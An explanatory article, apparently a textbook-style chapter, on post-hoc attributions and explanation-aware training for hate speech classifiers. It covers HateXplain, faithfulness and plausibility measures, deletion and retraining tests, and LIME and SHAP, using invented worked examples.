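# Post-hoc explanations and explanation-aware training for text classifiers

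## Text classifiers, highlighted words and human rationales

A text classifier assigns a text a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. In content moderation, the text is usually a post, and the labels might be hateful, offensive and normal. Sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, and stance classifiers sort statements by whether the writer is for or against something. A moderator who has to confirm a removal, or a user who wants to appeal one, needs a reason as well as the probabilities. Researchers most often supply this reason as a set of highlighted words.

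The highlights can come from a tool that scores the words of a post after training. Developers can also train the model to produce them by rewarding it for highlighting the words that people marked as the reason for the label. It is fairly easy to check whether this reward changes the highlights, but harder to check whether it changes what the model's labels depend on, because the model could learn to highlight the marked words and still use other words to label posts.

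Large language models are taking over part of content moderation. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years and keep people for the highest-risk decisions. In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Meta wanted such models to handle more than 90 percent of the review for some content formats by the end of the year. Most controlled comparisons of explanation methods still use encoders, a smaller and older kind of model. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Disagreeing Rationales* that they use encoders to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

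### From a post to a probability

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the encoder that much of the hate speech research builds on. An encoder turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small final layer turns those into label probabilities. An invented and fairly mild example of a text to classify is the post "they are vermin and should leave".

A tokenizer first splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It also puts a special classification token at the front. Each token then gets a vector of 768 numbers (in the standard version of BERT). This vector is the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to.

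The vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer mixes them by attention, the mechanism on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the family of networks that BERT belongs to. For every token the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, scales the results and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and keys of length d, this is

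Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total. Suppose the classification token puts a weight of 0.5 on "vermin", 0.2 on "leave" and spreads 0.3 over the rest. Its new vector is then half the value vector of "vermin", a fifth that of "leave", and a remainder from everything else. In BERT the mixing runs in both directions, so the vector for "they" can take in information from "vermin" further along.

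Each layer of the standard BERT does this in 12 parallel "heads" with separate learned parameters, and combines the results. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps have a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output, so some information moves up through the layers without passing through attention.

After the last layer only the classification token's vector, h, matters for the label. The final layer computes a score for each label c and applies softmax again:

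z_c = W_c · h + b_c,  p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If the example post scores 3.0 for hateful, 0.4 for offensive and −0.4 for normal, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. An explanation of this prediction has to account for the 0.90 probability of hateful.

The parameters that produce that number come from two rounds of training. Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15 percent of the tokens and having the model predict them. Developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples for their own task. Fine-tuning adds few parameters (for three labels, a 3 × 768 weight matrix and three constants) but adjusts all 110 million. The usual fine-tuning loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.90 and about 1.20 for a probability of 0.30.

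Neither the parameters nor the intermediate numbers give a moderator a readable reason for the label. The parameters are the same for every post, so on their own they cannot show what mattered in this one. The intermediate numbers are specific to the post, but there are too many to read. If every word stays whole, the example has eight tokens, counting the classification token and an end marker. Each head then has 64 attention weights, and the 144 heads together have 9,216. Even a single weight can be misleading. After the first layer, the vector at "leave" already contains information from "vermin", so a large weight on "leave" in the tenth layer may be passing on information about "vermin". Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention would make models more interpretable, and they found heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Such findings help describe what a head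 does, but they don't explain why a post got its label.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the difficulty to the training objective. Standard training optimises prediction, and nothing in it creates readable variables tied to the prediction. The loss above depends only on the probability of the correct label, so a model that reaches 0.90 because of "vermin" and one that reaches it because of "they" have the same loss. The second model would be using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives an example from another task, where a classifier meant to recognise arguments tends to overfit to the vocabulary of particular topics and miss the general structure of argumentation.

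### Attributions and human rationales

An attribution is a score for how much each token contributed to the model's output, according to some method. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* describes attribution methods as techniques that approximate how informative each token is to the prediction. Two methods can give different scores for the same model and post.

A human rationale is the set of words an annotator marked as the reason for the label they chose. It involves no model. The table shows invented rationales from three annotators for the example post, next to an invented attribution for the classifier's output of 0.90.

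| | they | are | vermin | and | should | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | | | marked | | | |
| Annotator B | | | marked | | marked | marked |
| Annotator C | marked | marked | marked | | | |
| Share of annotators | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Attribution | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Of the two bottom rows, the row of shares summarises why people would call the post hateful, while the attribution row estimates what a particular model's output depended on. The rows look alike, and a moderator's screen would show both as a post with "vermin" in the strongest colour. Agreement between them is desirable but does not prove that the attribution is correct, since a method could score "vermin" highly for a model that actually relies on "they".

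Highlights also have a limit regardless of how they are obtained. *xList-Hate* (2026) argues that token scores do not show how abstract factors such as dehumanisation and incitement combine into a decision. In the example, "vermin" dehumanises a group and "should leave" calls for its exclusion. Highlighting both phrases shows a moderator where to look, but not whether either phrase alone would have led to the same decision.

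### The HateXplain dataset

Researchers need posts that people have marked word by word to train on human rationales or to score attributions against them. Mathew, Saha and colleagues released the usual dataset for hate speech with their paper *HateXplain* (2021). They took the idea from sentiment classification, where Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had asked annotators to highlight the text that supported a label and used the highlights to train a better classifier.

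HateXplain has 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with little moderation. Mathew and colleagues searched for posts containing terms from existing lists, and left out any with links, pictures or videos because annotators might have lacked the context to judge them. The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 621 who took part in a pilot, 253 went on to the main task. Three of them labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named any groups it targeted, and the majority decided. This gave 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. Mathew and colleagues set aside the other 919, on which all three annotators chose different labels. Ten target groups occurred often enough to keep: African, Islam, Jewish, LGBTQ, Women, Refugee, Arab, Caucasian, Hispanic and Asian.

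Gab supplied 88 percent of the hateful posts, and Twitter supplied 74 percent of the normal ones. Any spelling or phrasing that is more common on one site than the other therefore predicts the label to some extent, and a classifier could learn it as a shortcut.

When the majority labelled a post hateful or offensive, two or three annotators, not always the ones who had chosen that label, then marked the words that could justify it. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post on average, while the average post in the dataset has 23.4. The marks cluster on a small vocabulary. The three most common content words in the hate rationales, two slurs and a variant spelling of "Muslims", occur in 30 percent of all hateful posts. A model could match a fair share of the human marks just by highlighting slurs, but that would not help it with a post that contains none, such as "they are vermin and should leave".

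Mathew and colleagues did not ask for rationales for posts labelled normal, which make up about two fifths of the posts with an agreed label. This makes sense, because an annotator who calls a post normal has no hateful words to point to. Mathew and colleagues gave these posts a uniform target, in which every token gets the same weight (a sixth each, for a post of six tokens). Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, instead switched off the explanation part of the training for normal posts. Either way, no human marks show the model what a harmless use of a risky word looks like, so it can learn this only from the label.

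Muscato and colleagues stress that annotators often mark different words for the same label, so the "human rationale" for a post depends on how a study merges their marks. Eilertsen and colleagues kept a token if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale had marked it, which in the example leaves only "vermin". In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept every token that anyone had marked, which leaves five words, the whole post except "and". Mathew and colleagues averaged the marks, as in the table's row of shares, and rescaled the result to add up to 1.

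### Two families of explanation

One question separates the two families: did someone compute the explanation on a finished model, or did it take part in training?

A post-hoc explanation is an attribution computed on a trained model without changing it. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is a common tool for this. It deletes words from the post at random, records the model's probability for each altered version, and fits a linear formula to the results, using the coefficients as word scores. If the probability falls sharply from 0.90 whenever "vermin" is missing, "vermin" gets a high score.

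Explanation-aware training includes the explanation, as well as the label, in the model's objective or architecture. In the most common version, developers add an explanation loss, a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's attribution and a target, usually a human rationale. Eilertsen and colleagues applied this loss to the attention weights of the classification token in one head of BERT's eighth layer. In a training post like the example, weight on "they" would raise the loss and moving it to "vermin" would lower it. When the finished model labels a new post, the tokens with the most weight in that head serve as its explanation. Eilertsen and colleagues call such models "self-explaining", which assumes that the label depends on those tokens. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) uses the same method, but its target is words that experts marked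 as expressing moral concerns such as harm or fairness, rather than words marked as the reason for the hate label.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) observes that models trained to produce rationales aim for explanations people can follow, while post-hoc methods often aim for mathematical measures of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the output depended on. Methods don't have to divide this way, and the same paper proposes a post-hoc method that tries to achieve both goals.

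Post-hoc explanation and explanation-aware training can be combined. LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a classifier that learned from human rationales. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT to match its attention to the words people had marked, then took one set of highlights from the attention weights and another from LIME. Both sets come from the same model, which has an accuracy of 0.698, but they overlap with the human marks to different degrees. Qureshi and colleagues used LIME and three other attribution methods in the training loss, then used them again to explain the finished models. Readers therefore cannot tell from a method's name alone which family an explanation belongs to.

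We call the attribution method inside the explanation loss the guided attribution, and any other method applied to the same model non-guided. In Mathew and colleagues' model, attention is guided and LIME is non-guided. Training pushes the attention weights directly toward the human rationale, and they can move there even if the model's labels still depend on the same words as before. Apart from noise in the random deletions, LIME's scores can change only if the model's probabilities have changed.

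## Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight can look right to a moderator and still misrepresent how the classifier reached its decision. In the usual terms, given by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers have no agreed way to write down a network's reasoning process, so most tests check only whether the output depends on the highlighted words.

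An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Suppose a classifier labels "my Muslim neighbours brought us dinner" hateful because "Muslim" appeared mostly in hateful training posts. An explanation that highlights "Muslim" is faithful, but a moderator would not accept it as a reason for removing the post. A developer would still find it useful because it exposes the shortcut. If a classifier labels "they are vermin and should leave" hateful because of "they", an explanation that highlights "vermin" is plausible but unfaithful. The moderator would rightly confirm the removal, but would get no warning that the classifier could mislabel harmless posts containing "they".

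Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when someone acts on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. The tests should not use the correct labels either, because an explanation of a wrong prediction has to be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

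An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the built-in interpretability of "self-explaining" classifiers as a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc explanation.

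### Measuring agreement with people

Most of the scores in hate speech research come from the benchmark *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). *ERASER* collects seven English datasets with human rationales, on subjects from film reviews to medical trials, and proposes a common set of measures for them. It presents these measures as a starting point, without claiming they are the best.

Three of the measures concern plausibility. Suppose an annotator marked "vermin", "should" and "leave" in the example post, and the explanation highlights only "vermin". Precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotator marked, here 1 out of 1. Recall is the share of marked words that the explanation highlights, here 1 out of 3. Token-F1 combines them:

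Token-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.33 / 1.33 = 0.50

IoU-F1 starts from the "intersection over union" of the highlight and the rationale:

IoU = words in both / words in either = 1/3

DeYoung and colleagues count a match only if this overlap is above 0.5, so the highlight on "vermin" does not match. They then compute an F1 score from the matches. If every post has one highlight and one rationale, IoU-F1 is the share of posts that pass the threshold. However, DeYoung and colleagues defined the overlap for spans of text, so the score depends on how the rationale is divided. If it is split into the spans "vermin" and "should leave", the same highlight matches one of the two perfectly, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

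AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses the scores of all the tokens and needs no fixed highlight. Researchers lower the cut-off one token at a time, starting from the highest score, and record precision as recall grows. In the invented attribution for the example post, the top three words are "vermin" (0.55), "leave" (0.20) and "should" (0.12). The annotator marked the same three words, so the AUPRC is a perfect 1.00. The same attribution and rationale have now produced a middling score, a failure and a perfect score, mainly because the chosen highlight contained one word instead of three.

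Disagreement between annotators limits how closely a model can be expected to match their marks. DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators' marks with those of other annotators or of the majority in six of the ERASER datasets, and found average F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.87. Muscato and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 for HateXplain rationales, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

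None of these three scores uses the model's probabilities, so training with an explanation loss can raise them without changing what the predicted labels depend on. Testing that dependence requires changing the input.

### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind tests that use highlights: some words matter more than others, and each contributes independently. If that is right, then deleting the words with the highest scores should lower the probability of the label. For a text x, a predicted label c and a set of words S, the prediction drop is

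drop(S) = p_c(x) − p_c(x without S)

The label c is the one the model predicts for the full text, and it stays fixed even if the shortened text would get another label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits DeYoung and colleagues with codifying two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the highlighted words r, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else:

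comprehensiveness = p_c(x) − p_c(x without r)
sufficiency = p_c(x) − p_c(r alone)

Suppose the classifier gives the full example post a 0.90 probability of being hateful, the post without "vermin" 0.35, and "vermin" alone 0.80. Highlighting "vermin" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as faithful, so the highlight does well on both. A classifier that relies on "they" might also give the full post 0.90, but give it 0.88 without "vermin" and give "vermin" alone 0.10. The same highlight would be just as plausible, but its comprehensiveness would be 0.02 and its sufficiency 0.80, so it would count as unfaithful.

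The evaluator still has to choose how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, which reintroduces a little human judgement. They also averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and called the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The averaging works better for long documents than for posts, because 1 percent of an average HateXplain post is less than one word.

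DeYoung and colleagues found that the more plausible explanation of a model's output is not always the more faithful one. They applied several explanation methods to a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. Attention agreed better with the human rationales than LIME did (AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Random scores reached 0.259 and 0.058 on the two measures, so LIME was barely more plausible than chance on these reviews, although it was the most faithful of the methods as measured by comprehensiveness. On another dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored higher on both measures.

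Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model is more confident without the highlighted words, which suggests that the explanation is poor. Negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident with only those words than with the whole text. Eilertsen and colleagues, whose model has slightly negative sufficiency, suggest that the context interferes less with its predictions.

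Lower sufficiency counts as better, so a negative value looks like a very good result even when the highlight leaves out important words. If the classifier gives the post "my uncle calls them vermin and he is wrong" a 0.55 probability of being hateful and gives "vermin" alone 0.80, a highlight on "vermin" has a sufficiency of −0.25. But the highlight omits "he is wrong", which lowered the probability and which a moderator most needs to see.

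The model's confidence also limits the scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that comprehensiveness cannot exceed the original probability. A post's probability can drop further from 0.90 than from 0.50, even if both models rely entirely on the same word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, normalise the scores by dividing by the drop for a blank input. If a blank input gets 0.30, the full drop from 0.90 is 0.60, and the example's comprehensiveness of 0.55 becomes 0.92. Its normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.60 = 0.83, and here higher is better. They treat negative sufficiency as zero, so the insult quoted above would still get the maximum score of 1.

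*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changes of label instead of drops in probability. This is closer to what a user cares about, since a post is removed whether the probability is 0.60 or 0.90, but it misses changes in probability that do not change the label. Higher sufficiency is better in this version too, as it is in that of Hsia and colleagues, who reverse the sign of the original formula. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "sensitivity" to mean comprehensiveness. Comparing numbers across papers therefore requires checking the formulas first.

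### Texts the model never saw

Removing "vermin" leaves "They are and should leave". A classifier trained on whole posts was not trained on fragments like this, so its probability may fall because the text is strange rather than because "vermin" is missing. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this familiar objection needs a better argument. For a single trained model, they say, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. But people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, and the model's behaviour on fragments may have a different source.

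Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To test how important a word is, the researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, the placeholder for a hidden word. The input is then a lone mask token, whatever the word was, and the model's training for the task never included such an input. Its output therefore depends largely on the random starting values of its parameters and on choices such as the training settings. Every importance score for this model includes this arbitrary output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people take them to convey.

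A study's choice of deletion method can shift its faithfulness scores considerably. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two tasks and removed the same random tokens in five ways. They cut the tokens out, replaced them with the mask token, replaced their vectors with zeros, blocked attention to them, or averaged over words that a language model suggested for the gaps. For BERT on film-review sentences, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues recommend mask tokens or blocked attention.

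Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to include texts with random deletions in the training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a similar method using masked tokens. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52 points for standard models and 36 for models trained on texts with deletions. Hase and colleagues read such gaps as evidence that unfamiliar fragments inflate the scores, because it is easier to find a deletion that sends a standard model's confidence to 0 or 1. But part of the drop may reflect a real change in the model, since training on fragments could make it less dependent on any single word.

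### Retraining after deletion

Another answer is to delete the words from the training texts as well and train a new model on what remains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this test for images as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replaced the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest with a uniform value in the training and test images, then trained five new models from scratch for each setting. If accuracy falls further than it does after random replacement, the method has found informative pixels.

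Their strongest evidence for retraining comes from the random deletions. The original model had an accuracy of 76.68 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced, but new models trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, but the original model couldn't use it in that form. The gap would probably be smaller for text, because short posts are much less redundant than images, but the result shows how misleading a deletion test without retraining can be.

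When a text contains redundant words, evaluating an attribution by masking and retraining can make a correct attribution look worthless. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an attribution correctly ranks "great" first and the researcher masks it, a new model can still learn the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask a tenth of the tokens, retrain, recompute the attribution on the new model, and repeat until every token is masked. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top in the next round.

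They summarise the result by comparing two accuracy curves, one for tokens masked in order of importance and one for tokens masked at random:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the importance curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

A score of 100 percent would mean that the first round of masking removed everything useful, and a score of zero or below means the attribution did no better than chance. No attribution method was consistently best across eight datasets and two kinds of model. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 56.7 percent for RoBERTa on a sentence-pair task and −13.9 percent for an older recurrent network on the same task. Madsen and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

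Retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That argument is reasonable for judging an attribution method in general. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test can evaluate an architecture but not a specific trained model, which is a serious limit for a moderator who wants to know about the classifier now in use.

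Masking can also reveal the label. The attributions explain the correct label, so the procedure masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. A new model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review, which keeps accuracy high and makes the attribution look less faithful than it is. With explanation-aware training, if the attribution matches the human rationale, masking the top words would also remove the rationale, leaving no target words for the new model's explanation loss.

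### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues tested whether developers could improve comprehensiveness and sufficiency without improving anything else. They put a second BERT model, a "case detector", in front of a classifier and trained it to distinguish full texts, highlighted words alone, and texts with the highlighted words removed. Full texts went to the original classifier. The system set the probability of the predicted label to 1 for highlighted words alone and to 0 for texts without them.

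The classifier's F1 score on film reviews stayed at 92.4, and its explanations of full reviews did not change. But comprehensiveness rose steeply, as the table shows.

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, with the case detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

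Random highlights with the trick scored higher than every real method without it. Sufficiency improved much less on these reviews, because the highlighted words alone already gave the original classifier an average confidence of 85.8 percent.

A defender of the measures could reply that they correctly describe the altered system, since removing the highlighted words does make its confidence collapse. The disagreement is over whether behaviour on texts that nobody would write should count as evidence about behaviour on real posts. Hsia and colleagues think it shouldn't, and their experiment suggests that it can't count without some further check.

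A more practical reply is that nobody would build such a system in good faith. This reply works for comparisons between two explanations of one fixed classifier, since the classifier treats fragments the same way whichever explanation is being tested. It is weaker for comparisons between two classifiers. Explanation-aware training can change how confident a model is and how it handles fragments, so a model trained on rationales and a standard one could differ in comprehensiveness even if both base their decisions on the same words.

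Training a separate judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. EVAL-X, an earlier proposal, scores highlights with an independent model trained to classify randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues obtained high scores from it by highlighting the words in each review most typical of the predicted label in the training data. With ten such words per review, the judge recovered the correct label 83.7 percent of the time, against 92.5 percent for full reviews, a gap too small to count as suspicious under their 10 percent limit. These highlights used nothing from the classifier except its label. A tool that highlighted slurs whenever a post was labelled hateful could pass in the same way.

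### Soft deletion and conflicting scores

Zhao and Aletras object that ordinary deletion treats all the highlighted words alike and ignores the rest. Their soft versions of the measures use the whole attribution by randomly setting some of the 768 numbers in each BERT token vector to zero. For soft comprehensiveness, the chance of zeroing each number equals the token's attribution score. In the example post, "vermin" has a score of 0.55 and would lose about 422 of its numbers, while "they", with 0.10, would lose about 77. For soft sufficiency, the score is the chance of keeping each number. The model then classifies the altered input, and the drop in probability gives the result as before. No word disappears completely unless its score is extreme, so the input should stay closer to the model's training data.

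To compare the measures, Zhao and Aletras used "diagnosticity", the share of cases in which a real attribution gets a better score than a random one. Over four datasets and five attribution methods, diagnosticity was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, it was 0.462 for the soft version and 0.349 for the ordinary one. The soft versions are better, but choosing at random would get 0.5 if there were no ties. Diagnosticity assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, and where they aren't, a low value doesn't show that the measure is bad. Even so, these numbers are a good reason to give little weight to a small difference in scores on a single post.

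The measures also have little to detect when a model has learned little. DeYoung and colleagues found only marginal differences between real and random scores for models that performed badly. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes poorly performing models as an under-researched case and tests the measures on models that should have no real signal to rely on.

Soft and ordinary scores can rank the same systems differently. In Muscato and colleagues' results on HateXplain, Eilertsen and colleagues' method has better ordinary sufficiency than masked rationale prediction (−0.013 against 0.067) but worse soft sufficiency (0.283 against 0.145).

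Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts are not just noise, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. In an invented example, a classifier that looks for a group and an insult gives the post "they are vermin and filth" a probability of 0.90. Removing "vermin" lowers the probability only to 0.85, since "filth" is still an insult, while removing "they" lowers it to 0.60. "Vermin" alone gets 0.55 and "they" alone gets 0.05. Highlighting "they" therefore gives higher comprehensiveness (0.30 against 0.05), but highlighting "vermin" gives better sufficiency (0.35 against 0.85, where lower is better). Neither result is a mistake. The example violates the assumption that words contribute independently, because either insult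 can replace the other.

Shanklin and colleagues show that a third measure, infidelity, can conflict with both. It tests the sizes of the scores as well as the choice of words:

infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)²

The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual drops in probability, averaged over many alterations, so lower is better. The predicted drop is the sum of the attribution scores of the altered words. For example, if an attribution gives "they" a score of 0.10 and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.30, the squared error for that deletion is 0.04.

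They attribute the conflicts to the phrase "accurately reflects the model's behaviour", which leaves open which altered texts to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and that researchers should ask whether one is faithful enough for a given use. Shanklin and colleagues go further and say that the use should also determine the measure. They develop this argument for the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which by law must give the principal reasons for the refusal.

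The same reasoning applies to moderation. A user who wants to rewrite a removed post needs to know which words to take out, so the explanation should be tested by deleting the highlighted words, preferably with a count of how often the label changes. A moderator who sees only the highlighted words in a crowded queue needs those words to be enough for the decision, which is closer to sufficiency. In the "vermin and filth" case, the user would have to delete both insults, and could not have learned this from a highlight of a single word, however well it scored.

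## Explanations computed after training

A deletion test starts from an attribution, and attribution methods do not all measure the same thing. LIME and SHAP delete words and record how the model's probability changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each token's vector, while attention rollout and DecompX trace tokens through the layers. These methods can therefore give "vermin" quite different scores even when every calculation is correct.

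### LIME

LIME fits a linear formula to the model's probabilities for versions of a post with some words removed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) represents each version as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word removed.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does. By default it makes 5,000 versions of the post. For each version it picks a number of words to delete, from one to all of them with equal chance, and then picks that many distinct words at random. If a word occurs several times, every occurrence goes. Each version gets a weight that depends only on how many of the d distinct words are missing. With s words missing, the weight is

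weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2 × 0.25²))

For the six-word post "they are vermin and should leave", LIME gives a weight of 0.94 to a version with one word missing and 0.06 to a version with only one word left. It would therefore count the classifier's score for the post without "vermin" (0.35 in the earlier example) about 15 times as heavily as its score for "vermin" alone (0.80).

The last step is a weighted linear regression:

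estimated probability = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β₆z₆

Each z is the 1 or 0 for a word, and each β except the constant β₀ is that word's score. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words in the explanation. LIME first selects the most useful words with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits the formula with only those words. A word without a highlight may therefore still have had a small effect.

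Mardaoui and Garreau showed that when there are many versions and the weights are nearly equal, the coefficient is roughly proportional to the model's average output when the word is present minus its average output when other words are present. LIME therefore estimates how much a word raises the probability across many damaged versions of the post. If a model checks only whether one particular word is present, LIME correctly gives that word a score of 1 and the others 0.

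The constant 0.25 in the weight formula controls how much weight LIME gives to texts that differ more from the original post, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their experiments, the score for the word "came" was negative when the constant was about 0.1 and positive when it was above 0.2. The constant affects what the scores measure as well as how precise they are. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives empirical evidence that, as the constant approaches zero, LIME becomes leave-one-out deletion, which removes one word at a time from the full post.

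Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear formula that fits a model that is highly non-linear even close to the post. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits on the altered versions of the post and showing the user the result. This would help a moderator, since a list of coloured words looks the same whether the formula fits well or badly.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The words are the players, and the payoff is the change in the model's output. For word i in a post of n words, the score is

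φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

S runs over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. In other words, SHAP adds the words one at a time, measures how much the output changes when word i is added, and averages this change over all orders.

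Two words can be ordered in only two ways. Suppose a post consists of "vermin" and "leave", and the classifier gives a probability of 0.1 with neither word, 0.7 with only "vermin", 0.2 with only "leave" and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Change from "vermin" | Change from "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| "vermin" first | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| "leave" first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
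| Average (SHAP score) | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The scores add up to 0.80, which equals the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. On their own, the two words raise the probability by 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.7 in total. The other 0.1 appears only when both words are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. Someone who sees only the scores 0.65 and 0.15 cannot tell that any of the rise came from the combination.

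Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up word scores, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. A missing feature must get a score of zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word adds at least as much in every context. LIME's default settings do not guarantee all three conditions, but its regression produces Shapley values with a different choice of weights. Lundberg and Lee call this method Kernel SHAP. For a six-word post, Kernel SHAP gives each version with one word left the same weight as each version with one word missing, and six times the weight of each version with three words left, whereas LIME gives almost no weight to versions with one word left.

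An exact calculation needs every subset of the words. Six words have 64 subsets, but 23 words, roughly the length of an average HateXplain post, have about 8.4 million, so the software has to use a sample. It also needs a rule for handling missing words. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's output averaged over what the other words might be, given the words in S. Their approximations assume that the words are independent of one another, or even that the model is linear, and neither assumption holds for a transformer processing a sentence.

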